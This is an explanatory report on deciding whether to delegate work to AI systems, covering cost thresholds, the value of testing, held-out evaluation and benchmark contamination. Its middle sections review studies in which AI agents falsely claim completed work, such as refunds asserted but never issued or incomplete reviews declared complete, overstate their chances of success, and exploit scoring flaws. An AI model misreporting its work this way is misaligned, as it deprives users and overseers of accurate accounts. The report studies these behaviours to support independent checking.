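# Independent evidence for deciding whether to delegate work to an AI system

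## What a delegation decision needs to know

A delegation decision is the choice to let an AI system do a kind of work that a person did or would have done. It can cover a whole job or one recurring task, such as settling small insurance claims or fixing software faults. Whoever makes the decision has to estimate how often the system will get the work right. Asking the system is quick and produces a self-report, which is anything the system says about its own performance, whether a forecast before the task or a claim of completion after it. Independent evidence, meaning evidence whose errors do not come from the same source as the system's errors, takes longer to gather.

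In a hypothetical example, a manager's staff settle 1,000 small insurance claims a month. The manager describes the work to an AI adviser, a chatbot built on the same model that would do the work, and asks whether the model could take over. The adviser answers that the model would settle about 92% of the claims correctly, but the true figure is 57%. The adviser could make this kind of error without being dishonest.

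### Why a sincere adviser can be wrong

For the manager's purposes, an adviser is sincere if it would act on the number it gives. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested something close to this. They offered language models nine contracts in a row, each to solve a Python programming task, with $1 for a success and a $1 penalty for a failure. They chose the tasks so that each model had an even chance of solving them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. The models' choices roughly fitted the probabilities of success they had stated, whereas a bluffing adviser would have overstated its chances and then declined the contracts. The models did badly because their forecasts were too high. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found in *Blind Spots* that more recent agents also overestimate their success before they start.

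One explanation is training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests of language models reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, so developers who optimise for those tests end up with models that guess. Their argument concerns factual questions, but it plausibly also applies to questions about the model's own ability. The adviser in the example also has no record of how its earlier decisions on these claims turned out, whereas an experienced claims handler would have one to draw on.

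AI systems can also falsely report that work is complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, although it had pushed its work to the wrong place. Self-reports are much more accurate when a program can determine whether the work is right, but no such program exists for most insurance claims. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics written in the proof-checking language Lean, 2,959 of 2,969 final reports agreed with an independent grader, and the other ten were all false claims of success.

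The usefulness of a forecast depends on two properties. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities of success match actual success rates. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked success had a higher forecast than a randomly picked failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A system can have one property without the other. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, then tried to resolve them. Its forecasts for the 87 valid problems averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its AUROC was still 0.714. It resolved four of the 17 problems with forecasts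 of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Forecasts like these help a manager choose which problems to try first, but not determine whether the success rate is 92% or 57%.

### The decision rule

Even a correct success rate is not enough to decide whether to delegate. The manager also needs to know how well people do the same work. A human baseline is the measured performance of people doing the same tasks under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. It also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits its question about general ability. The manager instead needs a baseline from the staff who would otherwise settle the claims.

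With both success rates in hand, the comparison is a matter of expected cost. Let *a* be the cost of having the AI system handle one case and *h* the cost of having a person do it. Let *p* be the AI system's success rate, *q* the human success rate, and *L* the cost of a failure that nobody detects in time. Delegation is cheaper when

*a* + (1 − *p*)*L* < *h* + (1 − *q*)*L*

Solving for *p* gives a threshold:

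*p\** = *q* − (*h* − *a*)/*L*

Delegation is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the AI does the task correctly, is above the threshold *p\**. Suppose a claim costs $30 to settle by hand and $2 by AI, staff settle 95% of claims correctly, and each wrong settlement costs $400 in overpayments, appeals and rework. The AI saves $28 per claim before counting errors, so the threshold is 0.95 − 28/400 = 0.88.

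| Who settles the claim | Success rate | Direct cost | Expected loss from failures | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 95% | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| AI system, as the adviser forecast | 92% | $2 | $32 | $34 |
| AI system at the threshold | 88% | $2 | $48 | $50 |
| AI system, true rate | 57% | $2 | $172 | $174 |

The firm saves $16 a claim if the adviser's figure is used, but it loses $124 a claim on the true figure, because every percentage point below the threshold costs another $4. The threshold rises with the cost of failure. If a wrong settlement cost $4,000, the AI system would have to get 94.3% of claims right, almost as many as the staff. If it cost $100, 67% would be enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists the severity of failure and the difficulty of validating the outcome among the ways delegated tasks differ. Both affect the rule through *L*.

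Medicine had rules of this form before AI agents existed. Pauker and Kassirer derived the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient have equal expected value, and *The threshold model revisited* explains their model. For AI, *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a break-even reliability from a baseline reliability, a cost difference and the cost of failure. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) expresses the same idea as a comparison of risk-adjusted costs, so a large enough risk can cancel any saving in price.

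The success rate *p* belongs to the whole arrangement, including any human checking. *READY or Not* (2026) likewise defines reliability for an agent under a given oversight policy. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) identifies three ways a task can succeed: the worker does it, the AI system does it correctly, or the worker catches and corrects an AI error. Checking can make a weak system good enough to use, but it costs money. Suppose the manager pays $10 a claim for a reviewer who catches 80% of the AI system's errors, and staff redo those claims at their usual cost of $30 and success rate of 95%. The success rate rises from 57% to about 90%, but the direct cost rises from $2 to about $22 a claim, which raises the threshold to 93%. Once the cost of errors is included, the supervised system costs about $14 a claim more than the staff alone.

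### What a test is worth

At 1,000 claims a month, the firm loses $124,000 a month by acting on the adviser's forecast. A one-off test on 100 past claims costs $10,000, with experts paid $100 a claim to establish the right outcome. The firm would lose that much on the first 81 claims.

The manager does not know beforehand that the forecast is wrong, so a fair price for the test has to allow for the chance that it only confirms what the adviser said. This calculation is called the value of information. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 90% chance that the adviser is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is 57%. Delegating on the adviser's word then has an expected gain of 0.9 × $16 − 0.1 × $124, or $2 a claim. A manager who could learn the truth first would delegate only if the adviser were right, for an expected gain of 0.9 × $16, or $14.40 a claim. The difference of $12.40 a claim,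 or $12,400 a month, is the expected value of perfect information. The review of medical tests *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* treats this quantity as an upper bound on what further evidence is worth, since it combines the chance of a wrong decision with its consequences. This upper bound exceeds the test's $10,000 price within a month, but a firm with 20 such claims a month would need more than three years to reach that point. A manager who puts the chance of the bad case above about 11% should not delegate on the adviser's word.

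A real test gives imperfect information. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, therefore uses the value of perfect information only as a ceiling and calculates the value of the planned experiment separately. In the example the two values are close, because a system that is right 57% of the time will usually score between 47 and 67 on 100 claims, while one that is right 92% of the time will usually score between 87 and 97. The same test could not reliably distinguish 85% from 90%, but confusing those two costs less, at $12 a claim for a system that is right 85% of the time.

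*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* advises doctors that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what happens to the patient. By the same principle, the manager could skip the test if a wrong settlement cost the firm $20, because the threshold would fall below zero and delegation would be worthwhile at any success rate.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses the average cost of failure, which a rare disaster can raise sharply. Suppose that on one claim in 1,000 the AI makes a mistake that costs $50,000, perhaps through a lawsuit, and that the staff never make this mistake. It adds $50 to the expected cost of every claim, three times the saving that the adviser promised. A 100-claim test has about a 90% chance of missing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method for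 forecasting rare behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of queries in the test. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests a more cautious rule for high-stakes work, in which the decision to delegate is based on a pessimistic estimate of the error rate instead of the mean.

A manager who estimates *p* from complaints will count every unnoticed error as a success. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 incidents in one continuously running AI agent system, some of which lasted for weeks, and describes a pattern in which the system turned an internal error into coherent but false output. Human checkers also miss errors, often while feeling confident. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people working with a coding agent. In 43 tasks where they rated their confidence, they had failed to deal with a hidden defect, and in 34 of those they rated it 4 or 5 out of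 5.

A success rate measured on last year's claims with last year's model is weak evidence once the claims or the model change. Higher volume can also push losses past a firm's limit, even if the AI system is just as reliable. Srivastava gives an invented scenario in which 1% of an AI system's actions are unsafe, each costs $200 if it gets through, and reviewers can check 600 actions a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. At 300 cases a day, the firm stays within its annual loss limit of $300,000 without any review. At 1,644 cases a day, it would have to stop about 75% of the unsafe actions, but the same reviewers can stop only about 31%. Srivastava's framework therefore doesn't carry evidence over to a version of the system with more authority or weaker supervision, and it gives safety controls no credit based on self-reports.

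The rule also assumes that the firm can reverse its decision. A firm that takes work back, as some have, needs people who can still do it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that in 2008 adopted software to calculate the depreciation of its clients' assets. The software worked very well, and the accountants stopped following what it did. When a less automated product replaced it, they could not carry out the process themselves. The researchers warn that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss while it is happening. *AI Debris* (2026) argues more generally that removing an AI system does not bring back the human capacity it displaced. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats that capacity as something a firm can choose to invest in. Its upkeep would then be a cost of delegating, to be added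 to *a*.

### Beyond one firm

The combined effect of many delegation decisions may matter more than any single decision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces both. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Firms that don't insist on strict human oversight outcompete those that do. People also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take over the task, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, since each system can do what its owner asked while society drifts away from human interests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios,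 points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Better evidence about success rates addresses only part of the concern. It can prevent delegation based on an inflated forecast, but when an AI system does clear the threshold, the rule favours delegation, and none of *a*, *h*, *p*, *q* or *L* accounts for the loss of human influence.

### Five independent checks

Five kinds of check can inform the decision without relying on the adviser's word. A held-out test estimates *p* by giving the system tasks with known answers that it has not seen in training or tuning. A comparison with human workers gives people and the AI system the same tasks, so it measures *q* as well. A pilot puts the system on a limited amount of real work before anyone decides about wider use. In a log audit, someone other than the system examines the recorded actions and outcomes of a system already in use.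 In a second-model review, another AI model, or another copy of the same one, judges the work. This review is independent only to the extent that the two models or copies do not make the same mistakes on the same cases.

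## How accurate AI systems are about their own success

Independent checks are more useful when an AI system's self-reports are less accurate. A system's forecast of its success can help a manager decide whether to delegate the work, and its later claim to have completed the work can help the manager decide whether to check the result. Researchers have tested both kinds of self-report against records the system did not write, such as automated test results or the final contents of a database.

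### Forecasts before the work

Barkan and colleagues ran the most thorough test of forecasts. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks and asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in a single attempt, warning that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. The models separately wrote the code, and automated tests checked whether it worked. Every model forecast a higher success rate than it achieved, although most gave higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. More capable models generally didn't forecast better, except in the Claude family, where they were less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they could solve. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved a short task before giving its forecast.

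Their contract experiment tested whether models correct their forecasts after experiencing failure. The researchers built all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts from 271 tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether its code had passed and how much money it had made. A perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and earned about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of its offers, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so the gain came from greater caution rather than better judgement about individual tasks. At the ninth contract, every model still forecast an average success rate above 50%.

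To test whether the models acted on these forecasts, the researchers looked, at each level of accumulated profit, for a cut-off probability above which a model accepted contracts. One cut-off correctly predicted nearly all of its decisions. A model at its cut-off should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If *w* is the profit so far, *c* the cut-off and *u* the value that the model's choices imply for a given profit, then

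*c* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *c*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

In an invented example, let *u* be the value a model places on profit, with *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. A cut-off of 60% at zero profit then gives *u*(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar matters 1.5 times as much as gaining one. For every real model, the implied value rose with profit, as rational choice requires, and every model was averse to risk. A manager therefore can't detect an inflated forecast by checking whether the system acts on it.

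A third experiment tested whether models forecast their own success better as they work through a long task. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in software projects, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and gave a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, as their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would solve, but later fell below its starting value as their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first tool call, and reasoning models did no better than the others. Asking for a progress update halfway through a task is therefore a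 weak safeguard.

The size of the error varies greatly between models. Suvarna and colleagues asked three models to forecast their success on command-line tasks, such as configuring systems and repairing code, and graded each model's 32 attempts at each task with the task's own checking program. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, forecasts exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark of 89 tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points, because the models lowered their forecasts by less than their success rates fell. On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The 35-point error in the insurance example is within the range of these results, but no standard discount would correct every model's forecasts.

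AI models often fail to recognise that a task is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking tasks that three strong models had solved and removing the tools that all the successful runs had used. Human reviewers confirmed that over 94% of a sample of 283 altered tasks were impossible. Nine models then had to decide, before starting, whether each task was feasible. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of them and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planning model and an executing model cut the average rate of wrong decisions to proceed from 54.6% to 17.5%. The measure counts only this kind of error, so an overcautious model would also score well.

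### Training models to forecast better

Developers can train a model to predict its own success, but the training can also change the ability being predicted. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to choose, before answering a question, between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. To determine the right choice, they sampled five of the model's answers to each question. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was correct. A multiple-choice science question needed three correct answers, because guessing succeeds more often there. After training, they sampled answers from the changed model and judged its choices against the new results.

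Models fine-tuned on the bare labels "solve" and "delegate" kept on average only 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct choice and penalised each wrong one, left performance intact. It also improved the choices made by one model, Qwen3-4B. The model's macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to both kinds of choice and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science.

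A version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on a stronger model's explanations chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But its choices were right only 79.0% of the time, less often than if it had attempted every question. A system can therefore accurately predict its overall success rate and still be no help in deciding which cases to hand over. The version trained by reinforcement learning made the right choice 87.8% of the time.

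*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied a similar idea to agents that work through many steps. At each step, the agent stated its confidence *c* that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt, training rewarded it with 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected reward is highest when *c* equals the true probability of success. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Much of this came from simple cues, since a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86. With those cues removed, the trained confidence still scored 0.63–0.81. In live runs, the trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

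Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from a model's internal activations and outperformed methods that used only its output. This requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model usually lacks. All three groups worked with models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to the largest systems. Training a predictor also requires many tasks with known outcomes, and a firm that had these for its own work could use them to estimate the success rate directly.

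### Claims after the work

An AI system that reports on its work afterwards doesn't have to predict whether it will succeed, but its report can still be wrong. A false success is a report that a task is done when the state of the environment shows it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. In a typical false success, an agent tells the customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. A program identified failed runs by comparing the final database with the state that the task required. Advani then sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by searching for phrases that assert completion or admit failure. A manual check agreed with the sorting for 91.5% of the 200 messages checked.

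Of the 1,730 failures, 616 (36%) were false successes, 753 were admitted failures and 361 were ambiguous. False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. These independent checks may explain the difference, but Advani could not rule out other causes because only one domain allowed them.

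Sorting messages by their wording can introduce errors, so Advani repeated the measurement on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping. The agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, and a program tests whether the task was done. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent wrote "success". Advani excluded agent designs that always write "success", since their reports carry no information. The models tested on AppWorld date from the period of GPT-4o, so this figure is weak evidence about current systems.

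These percentages are shares of failures, whereas a manager who receives a report of success needs to know how likely it is to be true. Let *p* again be the success rate and *f* the share of failures that the system reports as successes. If the system also reports every real success, the share of success reports that are true is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

On tau2-bench this comes to about 93%, counting the ambiguous messages as making no claim. Suppose the insurance system also reported 45% of its failures as successes. If it settled 92% of claims correctly, about 96% of its success reports would be true. At its actual rate of 57%, only about 75% would be true. The value of a completion claim therefore depends on the success rate, which is what the manager was trying to learn.

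In the worst case *f* is close to 1, and the claim adds almost nothing. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 web tasks twice, once on a normal website and once with a fault that a competent user could work around. One kind of fault returned an apparently successful response without saving anything. The researchers scored each run on the final state of the server. With the faults in place, 54–85% of the runs that the six main agents declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Declaring a run finished is weaker than explicitly claiming success, but some deployed systems may treat the two the same. Four of the six agents declared at least 99% of their runs finished, so their failure rate among those runs was almost the same as their overall failure rate. The faults lowered the agents' pass rates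 by 22.9 percentage points on average, compared with 10.0 points for people attempting 140 of the tasks for the first time.

An agent can also misreport how much of the work it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by asking them to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to report the scope of their review. Every collection fitted within the models' memory limits. The researchers used the transcript of each run to identify the files the agent had touched, counting a file if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's report with the list of files it had touched. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews,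 the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, against 32.4% for reviews that touched every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents improved coverage, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose it. These rates can't be generalised to all work. The researchers made the collections large and spread the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

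Researchers can also test how accurately models report failure by giving them tasks they can't complete. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks in which a necessary tool had visibly failed, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program. The tasks deliberately lacked the evidence needed to complete them, so any claim of completion was false. Each model answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people labelled all 3,600 responses. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses were false successes. Adding an instruction to disclose limitations and avoid unsupported claims reduced this to 9.3%. A stricter format, which required the model to state its status, evidence, limitation and next action separately, reduced it to 0.8%. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8% under the strict format,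 so the models weren't avoiding false claims just by refusing to help.

The false successes came mostly from prompts that pushed for them. Among the first three models tested with ordinary instructions, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. It was also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, but close to zero for neutral or urgent requests. The tool failed in every task, so the experiment can't show whether the strict format would also make models less likely to report real successes. Zhu and colleagues also didn't report a second round of labelling to test whether different people would agree.

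Judges have trouble agreeing on whether an agent overclaimed when no program or transcript can settle the question. *K-Bench* (2026) assesses agents on real scientific requests. Its three judges marked overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments, more often than any other fault. At least one judge marked it in 54.4% of runs, but all three did so in only 12.9%. The measured rate on such work therefore depends heavily on how many judges must agree.

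### Newer models

There is some evidence that these are faults of older models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests whether a model presents figures it has reason to doubt without mentioning the problem, and reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was the first to get a perfect score. In another Anthropic test, Opus 4.8 summarised coding work that contained hidden failures and failed to disclose them 3.7% of the time. Success reports from newer models could also be more trustworthy simply because the models fail less often, as the formula above implies, even if they are no more likely to disclose the failures that remain.

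Independent studies that include recent models give a more mixed picture.

| What the study measured | Leading models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks attempted (Cheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.5: 24% | Qwen3.5-9B: 74% |
| "Finished" browser runs that had failed (Yin and colleagues) | Opus 4.7: 55%; GPT-5.4: 65% | GPT-5.4-mini: 85% |
| Incomplete reviews that hid the gap or claimed to be complete (Smyth and colleagues) | Opus 5: 59%; Fable 5: 75%; GPT-5.6-sol: 95% | Qwen3.8-27B: 82% |
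| False success after a tool failure, ordinary instructions (Zhu and colleagues) | Sonnet 5: 34%; GPT-5.6 Terra: 25% | Llama 3.1 8B: 6% |

Leading models are clearly better at recognising impossible tasks, but not consistently better at admitting that their own work is incomplete. Opus 4.8 did well on Anthropic's tests, but the later Opus 5 gave a misleading account of 59% of its incomplete file reviews. Good results on a developer's honesty tests may therefore not carry over to later models or other kinds of work. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models in Barkan and colleagues' forecasting experiments, were still overconfident.

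Targeted training has not stopped AI systems from misreporting their own success. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI responded to false claims by its o3 model with training on impossible tasks that rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training rewards work that looks complete, and that claiming to have finished a long or tedious task takes less effort than finishing it. Newer models are also not always more honest. Anthropic describes its later model Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

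### Uses for a self-report

Forecasts can still help a firm decide which cases to give the AI system first. In Hathidara's experiments on recorded runs, the 10% of steps with the highest trained confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step. A firm could let the system handle its most confident cases and send the rest to staff, provided it first measures how often the confident cases succeed.

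A firm can also correct forecasts if it records them alongside the outcomes. In Suvarna and colleagues' results, each model's overconfidence differed by only two or three points between the two benchmarks, while the gap between the best and worst models was about 25 points. A correction measured on one model may therefore carry over to similar work by that model, but the firm would have to measure it again after switching models.

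Admissions of failure deserve more trust than claims of success, because most false reports overstate success. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims from real coding sessions did so, as did all ten wrong reports in the benchmark of Lean proofs. A firm can act on admissions at little cost by passing those cases to staff. If the insurance system admitted 44% of its failures, the share Advani found on tau2-bench, staff would receive about 190 of the 1,000 monthly claims, and the overall success rate would rise from 57% to about 75%. The extra staff work would raise the threshold for delegation from 88% to about 89%, so the system would still fall well short.

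A system's report can also direct a checker to evidence. The strict format that Zhu and colleagues tested requires a system to name what it observed, such as a confirmation number or a test result. An insurance clerk can look up a payment reference in the firm's own ledger much faster than they can settle the claim again. The lookup confirms that the payment went out, but not that the amount was right.

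## Testing on held-out tasks

A held-out test counts how many unseen tasks the system gets right instead of relying on the system's forecast. In the insurance example, the manager draws past claims from the files, pays experts to determine the right outcome for each, and compares the system's settlements with theirs.

### Running the test

The test claims should be a random sample of the work the system would take over, including the incomplete forms and the blurred photographs. A manager who picks tidy claims will measure an easier job. Public benchmarks are also unrepresentative. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that current models can't do but that models may manage in a year or two. Expensive claims may be too rare to turn up in a random sample of 100, so the manager can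 deliberately include more of them and then weight the results to match their real share of the work.

The manager should set the grading rule before seeing any results, because errors are easy to excuse afterwards. A rule for claims might require the right decision, a payment within $20 of the experts' figure and a letter that gives the correct reason. The answers used for grading also need a reliable source. The staff's past settlements are free, but staff get only 95% of claims right. If the AI system and the staff made different mistakes, a system that was right on 92% of claims would agree with the staff on only about 87% (0.92 × 0.95) and would appear to miss the 88% threshold. If the system tended to repeat the staff's mistakes, its score would be too high.

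The system must not see the answers. Each claim file should therefore stop where a clerk would have made the decision, since a later letter about an appeal could reveal the outcome. The people who tune the system should not see the test claims either. Suppose they try ten versions of its instructions that each get 88% of claims right but make errors on different claims. The best of the ten will score about 93% on a 100-claim test by luck alone. METR avoids this, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by choosing a model's tools and settings on a small development set of tasks and then measuring the model on a separate, larger test set. Its staff also search the results for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and several people review the suspicious runs.

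METR runs each model six times on every task, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. But six runs of one task reveal much less about a model's overall success rate than one run on each of six tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, six runs on each of 100 tasks would estimate its success rate about as precisely as one run on each of 138 tasks. Repeats could still be good value for the insurer if its system behaved in the same way. Five extra runs on each of 100 claims would cost $1,000, while 38 extra claims would cost almost $3,900, mostly to pay experts. Repeats also show which kinds of claim the system gets wrong every time, and the manager can leave those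 with staff.

### How many claims

Suppose the system settles 92 of 100 test claims correctly. Its true success rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 100 claims would have given a slightly different score. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If *s* is the observed share of successes, *n* the number of claims and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

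(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a score of 92 out of 100, the interval runs from about 85% to 96%. This includes the 88% threshold, so the test doesn't establish that delegation would save money. A score of 460 out of 500 is also 92%, but its interval runs from about 89% to 94%, entirely above the threshold. Even a good system can miss the threshold by chance. If its true rate is 92%, the lower end of the interval will exceed 88% in about 18% of 100-claim tests and 82% of 500-claim tests.

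Whether the larger test is worth its price depends on how many claims the firm handles. A manager who began with no view about the success rate and then saw 92 correct out of 100 should put the chance that the true rate is below 88% at about 13%. If the rate is below 88%, it is probably only a little below, so the expected loss from delegating wrongly is about $0.95 a claim, and no further test could save more than that. A firm with 1,000 claims a month would take about three and a half years to recover the $40,000 in expert fees for the 400 extra test claims. An insurer with 20,000 claims a month would recover it in just over two months. The smaller firm can reasonably delegate on the first result and monitor the system's performance.

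Detecting rare disasters takes far larger tests. If a failure occurs at rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives an upper limit on *r* of about 3/*n*. After 100 claims without a disaster, the manager can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%. If each disaster costs $50,000, a rate of 3% would add $1,500 to the average cost of a claim. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 test claims without a disaster, at a cost of $300,000 in expert fees.

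The same arithmetic explains why METR does not estimate the length of tasks that a model can complete with 99% reliability. According to its note on limitations, this would take about 300 very different tasks for each band of task length, and 3/300 is 1%. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be allowed to be faulty, because if 2% had wrong answers, even a perfect system would score 98%.

A firm should repeat the test on the same claims whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, so that it can compare the two versions claim by claim. Suppose the old version gets 460 of 500 right and the new one gets 442, having corrected 12 old errors and made 30 new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time, so the manager would have good reason to keep the old version. Comparing only their overall accuracy could make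 the difference look like chance, because the intervals, 89–94% and 85–91%, overlap.

### Contaminated tests

Many firms skip their own test and rely on published scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that such scores have become a routine part of choosing a model. For coding, the usual score came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of each fault and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

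One reason was contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the tasks or their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 questioned each model about every task over 15 turns, adapting its approach. Because GPT-5 could see the human repair, a separate judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the new line of code and the line numbers where it belonged.

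Such knowledge affects scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a setting named "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI gave examples of contamination but didn't estimate how many points it added to any model's score, so a buyer can't correct a published score for it. Ganhotra also cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who studied two older coding benchmarks and found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data.

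Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 both mention signs of memorisation in their notes on coding scores. Some developers now also report results on their own private benchmarks, which are less likely to have leaked but which outsiders can't check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for its predecessor, without disclosing how it had built or vetted the tasks.

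An insurer's claim files have probably never been on the public internet, so a test the insurer builds from them is much less likely to be contaminated. The files could still leak through the test if the model's provider keeps them and trains on them. For its private tasks, METR uses only providers that agree to retain no data.

### Faulty tasks

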